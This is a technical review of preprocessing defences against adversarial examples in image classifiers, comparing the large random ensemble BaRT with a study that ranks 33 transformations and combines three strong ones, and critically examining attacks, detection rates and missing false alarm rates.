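# Few strong input transformations or many random ones: robustness and cost in preprocessing defences

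## Adversarial examples and defences that transform the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to see made the classifier label the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

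A preprocessing defence alters every input before the classifier sees it, for example by blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG file, in the hope of undoing the attacker's change. The classifier can stay as it is, so the defence is easy to add to a system already in use. Some designers chain many randomly chosen operations, as in the Barrage of Random Transforms, while others rank the operations and keep about three strong ones, which takes less computation for each input. Here, an operation is strong if it undoes or exposes a large share of the adversarial examples in a stated test. The test matters because an operation that defeats one attack may do little against another.

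The definition of an adversarial example must limit how much the attacker can change the input. Otherwise, replacing a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon would count as fooling the classifier. An altered version x′ of an input x is an adversarial example if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Some attacks instead use the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm), which stays small when many pixels each change a little. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails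 under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### How the attacks find their changes

Tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the total shift can be large even when each change is invisible. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. This reasoning also explains why preprocessing is appealing, since an operation may work even if it leaves much of the perturbation in place,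 provided it disrupts the alignment between the perturbation and the model's weights.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction that makes the error grow, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots. The same paper uses PGD for adversarial training, the main alternative to preprocessing, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers. That is expensive. With T attack steps, each batch of training data costs T + 1 times as much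 as usual, by the count of Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that causes an error by minimising ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ). Here δ is the change, f is a term that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and colleagues recommend this attack for L2 budgets and PGD for L∞ budgets, and warn against testing a defence with FGSM alone. These older methods are still current, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as a stronger benchmark for defences than FGSM.

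### A filter on four pixels

A toy classifier shows why filtering helps and where it stops helping. It scores an image of four pixels with the weights (3, −1, 3, −1) and accepts any image that scores above 1.5. The defence replaces the first two pixels with their average and does the same for the last two. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.15.

| Image | Pixels | Score without averaging | Score with averaging |
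|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attack on the bare classifier | 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Attack on classifier and filter together | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Unattacked striped image | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

An attacker who considers only the classifier lowers the pixels with positive weights by 0.15 and raises the others by 0.15. The score drops to 0.8 and the classifier rejects the image. Averaging cancels this attack, because each pair contains one pixel that went up and one that went down by the same amount.

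An attacker who knows about the averaging can plan for it. With the filter in place, the score is the sum of the four pixels, as if every weight were 1, so lowering each pixel by 0.15 reduces the score to 1.4 and the classifier rejects the image again. The filter still weakens the attack, because it halves the largest possible drop in score at this budget, from 1.2 to 0.6, and doubles the budget the attacker needs, from 0.0625 to 0.125. No attack on this image would succeed with a budget below 0.125. At 0.15 the defence fails, but a test using only the first attack would have missed the failure.

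Averaging can cause errors on images that nobody has attacked. In the striped image, it removes the contrast that the classifier relies on, so the classifier rejects an image it would otherwise correctly accept.

### What the attacker knows

The first attack in the table is a fixed attack, which the attacker computes on the undefended model and the tester then runs on the defended one. The second is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, is usually harder to defend against than a fixed attack but easier than an adaptive one. The attacker can train a substitute model and hope that its adversarial examples also fool the target model, or can estimate gradients by sending queries. Estimating gradients this way is slow. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries to estimate the gradient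 once, value by value, for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows a system's design and lacks only its keys. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to defences against adversarial examples. They let a defence keep its fresh random draws secret but assume that the attacker knows the distribution the draws come from. They call surviving a fixed attack an "absolute bare-minimum", and it gives little evidence of how the defence would fare against a better-informed attacker.

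Even an attacker who knows the defence faces two obstacles when using gradient methods. The first is that some operations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the attacker gets no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass, so the model receives the same input it would in use. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the operation with a smooth function that gives similar output. A compressed image looks much like the original, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it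 still succeeds.

Randomness also hinders the attacker, because if the defence crops each image differently, the gradient for one crop may be wrong for the next. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker instead draws several random transformations at each step, computes the gradient for each, and moves in the mean direction. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint in the physical world. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA against a defence that is both random and impossible to differentiate.

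### The first input transformations

Two papers from 2017 set the pattern for much later work on defences. One of them, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), tested five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, cutting the colour depth to 3 bits, and JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. The fourth, total variation minimisation, drops random pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with the rest. The fifth, quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. Under fixed attacks, averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40–60% of images, compared with at most 76% without an attack. Total variation minimisation and quilting gave the right label for 30–40%.

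Guo and colleagues then retrained the classifier on transformed images so that its predictions would stay the same when the defence altered the input, a property later work calls invariance. Quilting now stopped 80–90% of the attacks, but part of that gain came from the change of network, since the attacker had computed the adversarial images on the old one. When the attacker targeted the retrained networks, still without knowing the transformation, the better defences classified at most about half of the images correctly.

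Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used only two operations. Their defence enlarges each image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to reach 331, which allows 12,528 patterns. On images that the Inception-v3 classifier had classified correctly, a fixed Carlini-Wagner attack cut accuracy to 0%, and the random layers restored it to 96.9%. Accuracy on the unattacked images fell from 100% to 97.3%. Against FGSM at a budget of 10/255, the same layers raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to iterative attacks overfitting to the exact network they target. One of their side experiments supports this explanation. Resizing images from 330 to 331 pixels, with no randomness, raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%.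 This is better evidence that the attack was brittle than that the defence was robust, and within months Athalye and colleagues had reduced accuracy under both the Guo and the Xie defences to 0% with adaptive attacks.

### What the designer can set

The early defences already involve the four quantities that a designer controls. Chain length, k, is the number of operations that the defence applies in sequence to a single copy of the input. Xie and colleagues used two. Intensity is how much each operation alters the input, and it is set by parameters such as the width of a blur, the level of added noise or the JPEG quality. Too little intensity leaves the perturbation effective, but too much damages ordinary photographs, as averaging damaged the striped image. Xie and colleagues kept their range of sizes narrow for this reason.

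The number of copies, n, is the number of separately transformed versions of one input whose predictions the defence combines. Guo and colleagues' 30 crops are 30 copies. Each copy needs its own pass through the classifier, which is the largest part of the computation, so that part grows in proportion to n. A longer chain of transformations adds only preprocessing. More copies do not always raise accuracy much. When Guo and colleagues combined the prediction for a quilted copy with predictions for ten smoothed copies, and in some runs added crops, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points.

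The last choice, which divides the two schools most sharply, is whether to fix the operations or draw them at random. Picking three different operations from ten and applying them in any order gives 720 possible chains. Xie and colleagues thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 of their patterns at once. Carlini and colleagues reply that the attacker seldom has to, because an example that fools the model on a moderate number of draws will often fool it on the others. The four-pixel filter is an extreme case. If it averages the first pixel with either the second or the fourth, chosen at random, and averages the remaining two together, the score is the total of the four pixels either way, so the same attack beats both versions.

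### Correcting an input or flagging it

A defence can use a transformed input in two ways. The first is to classify the transformed input and accept the result. The measures for this use are clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs classified correctly, and robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under a stated attack. The second is to compare the classifier's predictions before and after the transformation and flag the input if they differ. The measures for this use are the detection rate, the share of adversarial examples flagged, and the false alarm rate, the share of unattacked inputs flagged.

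*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) builds a detector of this sort from reduced colour depth and smoothing. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. Against eleven fixed attacks, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with false alarms on about 5% of clean inputs. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with the ImageNet figures raises about 59 false alarms for every attack it catches. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more attacks, so Carlini and colleagues ask for the full trade-off curve instead of a single point.

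A defence can detect an adversarial image even when it can't correct the classification, because detection only requires that the transformation change the classifier's answer. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) recommends squeezing mainly for detection, because relying on the squeezed prediction alone may give attackers new openings. But detection misses adversarial images that are classified the same way before and after the transformation. In the four-pixel table, averaging changes the verdict on the first attacked image, so the detector catches it, and also on the striped image, which is a false alarm. The second attacked image scores 1.4 both before and after averaging, so it isn't flagged. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked feature squeezing with images of this kind.

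## The large random ensemble and what it was shown to resist

By 2019, researchers had used adaptive attacks to defeat the best-known input transformations individually, and had also broken combinations of two or three. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, responded by combining many more. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 operations and applies up to ten to each image, in random order and with random settings. They deliberately chose kinds of operation that attackers already knew how to beat, so any resistance had to come from the combination. NVIDIA, which took part in the work, reports in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* that the team could defeat each of the 25 every time when it was used alone.

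### From image to prediction

BaRT sorts its operations into ten groups. Five groups hold a single operation each: cutting the colour depth, JPEG compression, swirling the picture around a point, adding noise, and disturbing the image's frequencies. The rest hold two ways of zooming in, four shifts of colour, three adjustments of contrast, four ways of blending colours into grey, and seven filters for removing noise. For each image, the defence follows four steps:

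1. It picks k of the ten groups at random, never the same one twice, and takes one operation from each.
2. It draws random parameters for each operation.
3. It applies the k operations in a random order.
4. It passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier is ResNet50, a standard image network. Raff's team took a version already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on transformed images, because a network will often misclassify a swirled grey photograph if its training data included none. Later work found that such training can also weaken a random defence.

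The settings vary widely. JPEG quality ranges from 55 to 95, centred on the 75 that Guo and colleagues used. The random zoom trims 10 to 50 pixels, drawn separately for each edge, from a 224-pixel image and enlarges the rest to the original size. The noise operation picks one of six kinds of noise and, half the time, treats each colour channel separately. Gaussian blur, one of the seven filters, has a width between 0.1 and 3 pixels. A width of 0.1 leaves the image practically unchanged and a width of 3 removes fine detail, so a chain of ten operations may include some that do almost nothing.

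Raff and colleagues set these ranges by eye, using ten training images and adjusting each operation to the point where they felt they could still reliably tell what the picture showed. They left more careful tuning to future research. The ranges therefore reflect how much distortion a person can tolerate and still recognise an image, which may have little to do with how much an operation disturbs an attack.

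Some details of BaRT are also uncertain. For one of the colour shifts, the written description allows changes of up to 0.25, but the code printed with it stops at 0.05. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that the BaRT team could not release its official code or trained model, so anyone who wants to test BaRT has to rebuild it.

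### How many combinations there are

With ten groups, there are 10!/(10 − k)! ordered ways to choose k of them, which gives 720 for three groups, 30,240 for five and 3,628,800 for all ten. Half of the groups also offer a choice of operation, which raises the totals to about 1.5 million chains at five operations and 2.4 billion at ten, before counting the random parameters. Mucsányi and colleagues describe BaRT as a response to EOT, since an attacker who averages over random draws needs many more draws when the pool of transformations is this large.

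Raff's team makes the stronger argument that, with enough possible chains of transformations, there may be no single perturbation that works against most of them. The attacker needs such a perturbation because they have to commit to it before the defence randomly draws a chain.

But the counts overstate the variety. Some chains have the same effect, since blending the colours into grey and then zooming gives the same picture, apart from rounding, as zooming and then blending. At ten operations, the choice of groups is no longer random, and the attacker knows that BaRT will swirl, compress, zoom and grey every image. Only the order, the parameters and the choice within five of the groups still vary. The attacker cares about how much the useful direction changes from one chain to the next, which a count of chains doesn't measure. In the four-pixel example, the same attack defeated two different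 filters.

### The attack and its results

Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attacker who knew the defence but could not predict its random draws. Many of the operations have no usable gradient, so the team used BPDA, training a small neural network to reproduce each operation's output from the image, the coordinates of each pixel and the random parameters.

The attack combined these imitations with EOT and PGD. At each step, the team averaged gradients over up to 40 draws, which NVIDIA describes as far more than earlier research had used. Over 40 steps, that comes to up to 1,600 gradients per image.

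The table shows NVIDIA's published ImageNet results, in per cent. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its top five choices.

| Model | Clean top-1 | Clean top-5 | Attacked top-1 | Attacked top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, undefended | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
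| ResNet50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

BaRT lowers clean top-1 accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the classifier keeps some of its accuracy under an attack that reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero. The attack still removes about three-quarters of the correct top-1 predictions when BaRT applies five operations, and a little under half when it applies ten.

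The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 24 times over previous work, the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. For top-5 accuracy, the ratio is about ten. The 24-fold figure is so high in good part because the comparison was weak. The adversarially trained model had been prepared for FGSM, the one-step attack, but the test used PGD. Under FGSM, the same model did better than BaRT.

NVIDIA gives no perturbation budget for the table. In a separate run with five operations, a budget of 8/255, 40 steps and 10 draws per step, top-1 accuracy was 19.4% and top-5 accuracy was 55.4%, close to the table's figures for five operations. Raff and colleagues report that BaRT still had some effect at 32/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to an eighth of its full range.

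BaRT did best against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a speed-limit sign in place of a stop sign. With ten operations, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. The tests used 1,000 images, and zero successes in that many attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer has a much easier task, as the table shows.

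*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original evaluation used only ImageNet and included no black-box attacks. The lack of black-box tests matters because BaRT seems to resist attacks largely by making the attacker's gradients less useful, and some black-box attacks never compute gradients. However, randomness can hinder these attacks too, and *Beware the Black-Box* tested BaRT partly because of earlier claims that randomness often does so.

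Some later work describes five as the recommended number of operations. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues (2024), in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, attribute that recommendation to BaRT, but also describe it as a suggestion to use more than four. But in the 2019 results, using ten operations instead of five more than doubled top-1 accuracy under attack, with no further loss of clean accuracy. Five may have come to look like a recommendation because Raff's team used five operations when they tested several copies of each image.

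### Longer chains or more copies

The figures in the table come from a single transformed copy of each image. In further experiments, Raff and colleagues averaged the predictions for up to 13 copies, each with its own random chain of five operations. To keep the test fair, they gave the attacker 40 PGD steps per copy, or 520 steps against 13 copies, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Averaging restored clean accuracy to that of the undefended network. Under attack, averaging over 13 copies raised top-5 accuracy from 55.4% to 71.4% but did not improve top-1 accuracy. The team suspects that the transformations destroy small details that separate related classes, such as similar breeds of dog. The correct label then often ranks near the top but not first.

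They also compared ways to divide a fixed number of operations. Nine operations can be arranged as one chain of nine, three copies with a chain of three each, or nine copies with one operation each. A single long chain gave the best top-1 accuracy under attack. More copies with shorter chains gave better top-5 accuracy and better results on clean images, but targeted PGD attacks succeeded more often.

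These comparisons cover few arrangements between the two extremes. With up to ten operations in total, only the three-by-three arrangement had more than two copies and more than two operations per copy. The team later extended the total to 16 by allowing groups to repeat, and saw broadly similar results. All arrangements of nine operations also count as equal in the comparison, although nine copies need nine passes through the classifier.

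### Why the attack failed

Raff and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attack's gradients. They ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 40 steps and 40 draws per step, and recorded each gradient's length and its absolute cosine similarity to the previous gradient. This similarity is 1 when the two gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Operations (k) | Mean gradient length | Mean similarity of successive steps |
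|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.65 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 21.27 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 6.97 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 3.92 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.013 |

The gradients shrink as the chain grows but stay large enough for a stable calculation, so the team could rule out vanishing or exploding gradients, which had made some earlier defences look stronger than they were.

Successive PGD steps point in clearly related directions when there is one operation, but are almost at right angles to each other when there are ten. The team concluded that PGD was wandering because no single perturbation could beat so many chains of operations. Against a single copy with five operations, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 520 lowered top-1 accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. The team calls these results informative but does not claim they prove that BaRT will always work.

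The same pattern could appear if a successful perturbation existed but the gradients were too noisy to lead the attacker to it. Suppose each draw gives the true average gradient g plus random noise with mean squared length σ², and g hardly changes from one step to the next. If the attacker averages m draws, the similarity of successive estimates is roughly

‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + σ²/m)

With 40 draws, a similarity of 0.013 means that the noise in a single draw is about 55 times as long as g. Under these assumptions, there would still be a good direction to follow, but the attacker would need about 3,000 draws per step to raise the similarity to 0.5, or about 570 with five operations. The measured 0.013 is also higher than the value of about 0.002 expected from completely random directions in an image with 150,528 values, but real gradients are less evenly spread, so the true chance level is probably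 higher.

The 520-step test can't settle the question, because the team used only 10 draws per step and kept the same imitation networks. Random noise alone should matter less with more steps. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result for smooth, convex problems in which the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T + σ/√T, given a suitable step size. In that ideal case, 13 times as many steps would cut the noise term by a factor of about 3.6, but would not remove a systematic error in the gradients.

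The imitation networks are a likely source of such an error. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that each pixel in a network's output can depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, whereas BaRT's random zoom can move a pixel by as many as 50. When they attacked a rebuilt BaRT with exact gradients wherever these were available, many more attacks succeeded. The original method had therefore missed successful perturbations, at least for that version.

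NVIDIA also defends BaRT by pointing to the computation needed to attack it. As in cryptography, a defence can be good enough if breaking it takes more computation than an attacker is willing to use, and running all the attacks on BaRT took almost a year of computing time on DGX machines, NVIDIA's servers for deep learning. But that total covers the hundreds of jobs in a whole study. Someone who wants to alter one image needs only one run and has to train the imitation networks only once. Even a run with 3,000 draws at each of 40 steps would take 120,000 gradients, 75 times as many as a run with 40 draws per step.

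## Ranking 33 transformations and combining the three strongest

BaRT picks operations without regard to how well each one works, so a chain of five may contain several that contribute little. Liu and colleagues, a team at Accenture's security laboratory, tested 33 operations to see whether a defence needs so many. They concluded that three well-chosen operations protect a classifier more reliably than five random ones and take less computation per image. Their study is the most direct evidence for using a few strong operations, but it omits several figures needed to judge that conclusion.

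The list of 33 transformations is mostly BaRT's 25 operations, with six kinds of noise listed separately and JPEG compression listed twice. The new entries are the random padding that Xie and colleagues used and the Wiener filter, a smoothing method.

### How the study ranked the operations

The team used two classifiers, Inception V3 for ImageNet and a CIFAR-10 network they call Carlini, and did not retrain either on transformed images. Their detection rule, taken from Xu and colleagues, flags an image when transforming it substantially changes the classifier's prediction.

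In the first stage, the team tested each operation alone, in pairs, and in sets of five drawn at random from five different groups, and collected 48,000 detection rates. There are 42,195 such sets of five, even ignoring order, so 48,000 results spread over several attacks and two classifiers can cover only some of them.

When the team ran PGD against Inception V3, 9% of the ensembles detected none of the adversarial images and 32% detected fewer than half. Some of these ensembles had five or more operations, including one that combined JPEG compression, a disturbance of the image's frequencies, a colour shift, a Gaussian operation and a cut in colour depth. Five operations can therefore be too weak even against a fixed attack, but we can't tell how often a random set of five fails, because the percentages pool ensembles of different lengths.

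The second stage selected the strong operations, using the CIFAR-10 network. To repeat it, a developer would follow these steps:

1. Attack the classifier with FGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 of the pixel range (about 3/255, 13/255 and 26/255), and with the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.
2. Test each of the 33 operations alone 100 times against both attacks and record the detection rates.
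3. Take the four operations with the highest rates and the four with the lowest.
4. Combine them in pairs (two strong, two weak, or one of each) and in triples (three strong, or two strong and one weak).
5. Stop adding operations when another one barely raises the detection rate.
6. Test the best triples against further attacks and on other classifiers.

The two attacks gave similar rankings:

| Attack | Four strongest | Four weakest |
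|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Wiener filter, mean filter, median filter, Chambolle denoising | Colour reduction, LAB shift, YUV shift, mean bilateral filter |
| Carlini-Wagner | Chambolle denoising, mean filter, median filter, random padding | Colour reduction, LAB shift, YUV shift, non-local means |

LAB and YUV are colour encodings, and the two shifts change the encoded values. The mean bilateral filter and non-local means smooth an image selectively to preserve its edges.

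The final shortlist only partly followed the ranking. It consisted of the four transformations that ranked highest against FGSM, plus rescaling, which was in neither top four but which the team added to get more results. The list left out random padding, which had ranked in the top four against Carlini-Wagner, and adaptive histogram equalisation, which evens out contrast region by region and had been strong against most attacks in the first stage.

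Liu and colleagues do not report the filters' settings, the detection threshold, the number of images, or PGD's budget and number of steps, so anyone repeating the study would also have to choose these.

### Results for pairs and triples

The published figures for pairs cover FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network.

| Pair | Pairs reported | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter and another strong operation | 3 | 100% |
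| Two strong operations, no Wiener filter | 3 | 95–99% |
| One strong and one weak operation | 8 | 84–96% |
| Two weak operations | 6 | 30–42% |

Pairs with at least one strong operation had far higher detection rates than pairs with none. The rate averaged 37% for two weak operations, 93% for one weak and one strong, and 98% for two strong.

The benefit of a second strong operation is less consistent. The mean filter caught 95.3% of attacks when paired with Chambolle denoising, another strong operation, but 96.3% with the LAB shift and 95.7% with colour reduction, both among the weakest. Much of the strong pairs' lead comes from the Wiener filter, which scored 100% in all three of its pairings with other strong operations. A third operation could not improve on those pairs, so two would have been enough against FGSM under the study's stopping rule.

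All of these differences probably rest on small samples. The study gives no sample size, but every lowest and highest rate it lists for pairs fits a fraction with a denominator of 29, 33 or 37. For example, 0.2414 is 7/29, 0.9394 is 31/33 and 0.9189 is 34/37. This suggests that each run used about thirty adversarial images. One image would then change a rate by about three percentage points, which is more than the differences between the mean filter's partners. Repeating a run 100 times averages out the operations' random settings, but if the images stay the same, it doesn't improve the estimate of how the operations would do on other images.

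In the final test, the team ran FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks against all ten possible triples of the five shortlisted operations. The detection rate was 100% in 65 of the 70 results and between 96% and 98% in the other five, which came from three of the triples. If these runs were the same size as the earlier ones, each of the five could reflect a single missed image, since missing one in 29, 33 or 37 gives 96.6%, 97.0% or 97.3%. But at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on thirty images is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The team reports similar results on ImageNet with Inception V3 and ResNet-50 but gives no figures.

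### What the winning operations do to an image

The **mean filter** replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a window around it. FGSM moves every pixel up or down by ε, so a three-by-three filter averages nine of these shifts. The remaining perturbation is typically about a third of ε if the directions are random, and the full ε if all nine pixels moved the same way.

The **median filter** takes the middle value of the window. Suppose eight of the nine pixels have values between 49 and 52, and an attacker has set the ninth to 200. The median is still about 51, while the mean rises to about 67, so the median filter is good at removing large changes to a few pixels. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a two-by-two median filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 0% to 85% under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits how many pixels can change.

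The **Wiener filter**, in its usual form for removing noise, adjusts the smoothing to the local contrast. It computes the mean m and variance v of the window around a pixel x, compares v with an estimate s of the noise variance, and outputs

m + (v − s)/v · (x − m)

when v is larger than s, and m otherwise. With a noise variance of 25, a window with a variance of 100 keeps three-quarters of the pixel's difference from the mean, and a window with a variance of 20 keeps none of it. The documentation for Octave Forge's *wiener2* describes the effect as stronger smoothing in low-contrast regions and less blurring of edges. In the version from SciPy, a Python library, the default noise estimate is the average local variance of the whole image. Some of that variance is real detail, so with this default any region with less contrast than average becomes a plain local mean.

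The Wiener filter was the most successful operation against FGSM, but the study does not specify which version it used. The version in scikit-image's *skimage.restoration* tries to reverse a known blur while limiting the fine detail it restores, because that detail may be noise. The Octave Forge version averages neighbouring pixels, and its default window for a colour image covers all three colour channels, so it also averages red, green and blue together. A filter set up this way would drain colour from the image, and its detection rate would reflect that loss as well as the smoothing.

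**Chambolle denoising** looks for an image u that stays close to the input f but varies less from pixel to pixel. It minimises the sum, over all pixels, of

|∇u| + (λ/2)(f − u)²

where |∇u| measures the change between neighbouring pixels and a smaller λ allows more smoothing. On a flat row of pixels, a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε adds 2ε per pixel to the first term. Removing it adds (λ/2)ε² to the second. With ε at 8/255 and λ at 10, the default in scikit-image, leaving the pattern in place costs about 13 times as much as removing it, so the method removes it. The outline of a large object survives, because erasing it would mean changing many pixels by a large amount. The result tends to look like a cartoon, with flat patches of colour.

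**Rescaling** is BaRT's random zoom, which trims the edges of the image and enlarges the rest. Each new pixel is a blend of neighbouring old ones, and the perturbation no longer lines up with the positions the attacker chose. BaRT trims up to 50 pixels from each edge, but a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so the study must have used different settings.

The two colour shifts were weak because they change large areas by about the same amount, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels and therefore most of the perturbation. The study ranks non-local means among the four weakest operations against the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, but Xu and colleagues found that one version of it caught 89–98% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different classifiers and possibly different filter settings, so a ranking from one system may not hold for another.

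### Detection rates without false alarm rates

Liu and colleagues publish no false alarm rate and no threshold for a "substantially different" prediction. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every image also catches every attack. The ranking therefore doesn't show which operations undo an attack and which damage any image enough to change the classifier's answer.

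This is a serious problem because the results fit both explanations. Most of the highest-ranked transformations remove fine detail, and a 32-pixel image has little of it to lose, while most of the lowest-ranked ones leave the image nearly intact. The study also found that most ensembles detect more attacks as they get longer. That would happen even if the transformations only damaged the images, because neither classifier had learned to recognise heavily transformed images.

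Xu and colleagues' results show how much the false alarm rate can matter. Their score measures the difference between the two predictions, from 0 when they are identical to 2 when the classifier is certain both times but gives different answers. They set a separate threshold for each filter so that no more than 5% of the clean images used for tuning exceeded it. The table gives their detection rates for successful attacks on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method is a repeated form of FGSM and a close relative of PGD.

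| Median filter | Threshold | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini-Wagner (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.13 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 98–100% |
| 3 × 3 | 1.94 | 4.2% | 25.0% | 66–93% |

The larger filter alters the image more but detects fewer attacks. It needs a threshold close to the maximum because it also makes the classifier switch to a different label with high confidence on some clean images. A ranking based on detection alone could easily have put the larger filter first.

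Every strong pair in the 2024 results detected about 95% or more of FGSM examples, while the better median filter in the table detected fewer than one in five. A looser threshold is the simplest explanation, but the studies also differed in their classifiers, attack budgets and number of filters.

Existing data give a rough idea of the missing false alarm rate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the two-by-two median filter lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.84% to 89.29%. The filter must have changed the predicted class of at least 5.55% of the clean images, so a detector that flags every change of class would have at least that false alarm rate with just one mild filter. Three smoothing filters in a row would probably have a higher rate. *HAWKEYE*, a 2019 paper that proposes a rival detector, tested feature squeezing on a perturbation size that feature squeezing's threshold was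 not designed for. It caught 58% of the attacks. Lowering the threshold raised this to 90%, but the detector then also flagged 17.9% of clean images.

A standard way to avoid this problem is to score a set of clean images, choose an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold at the score that only that share of the images exceeds. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this without adversarial images, using 2% as an example rate. The rate can still change on new images. Xu and colleagues tuned their ImageNet detector for a rate under 5%, but it flagged 8.33% of the held-out clean images. A fair repeat of the 2024 ranking would set a separate threshold for each operation and each triple, then compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

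High detection rates also show only that the classifier's answer changes, not that it becomes correct, so the triples that detected all the PGD examples may or may not have restored the right labels. Low detection rates are more informative, because an operation can't correct a wrong answer without changing it. The ensembles that detected no PGD examples would therefore have corrected few or none of them for that classifier.

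### Which attacks the triples faced

The study describes no attack that took the winning triples into account. It describes FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner as attacks on the classifier, with the triples applied afterwards, so they are fixed attacks. The study also used BPDA, but apparently not in the final test. Seven attack settings (three FGSM budgets, three versions of Carlini-Wagner and one PGD attack), each tested on ten triples, account for all 70 results.

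Liu and colleagues address adaptive attacks indirectly, by arguing that PGD is stronger than the BPDA attack used against BaRT. But BPDA only supplies gradients for an attack such as PGD, and Raff and colleagues used the two together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, also uses BPDA as one part of an adaptive attack.

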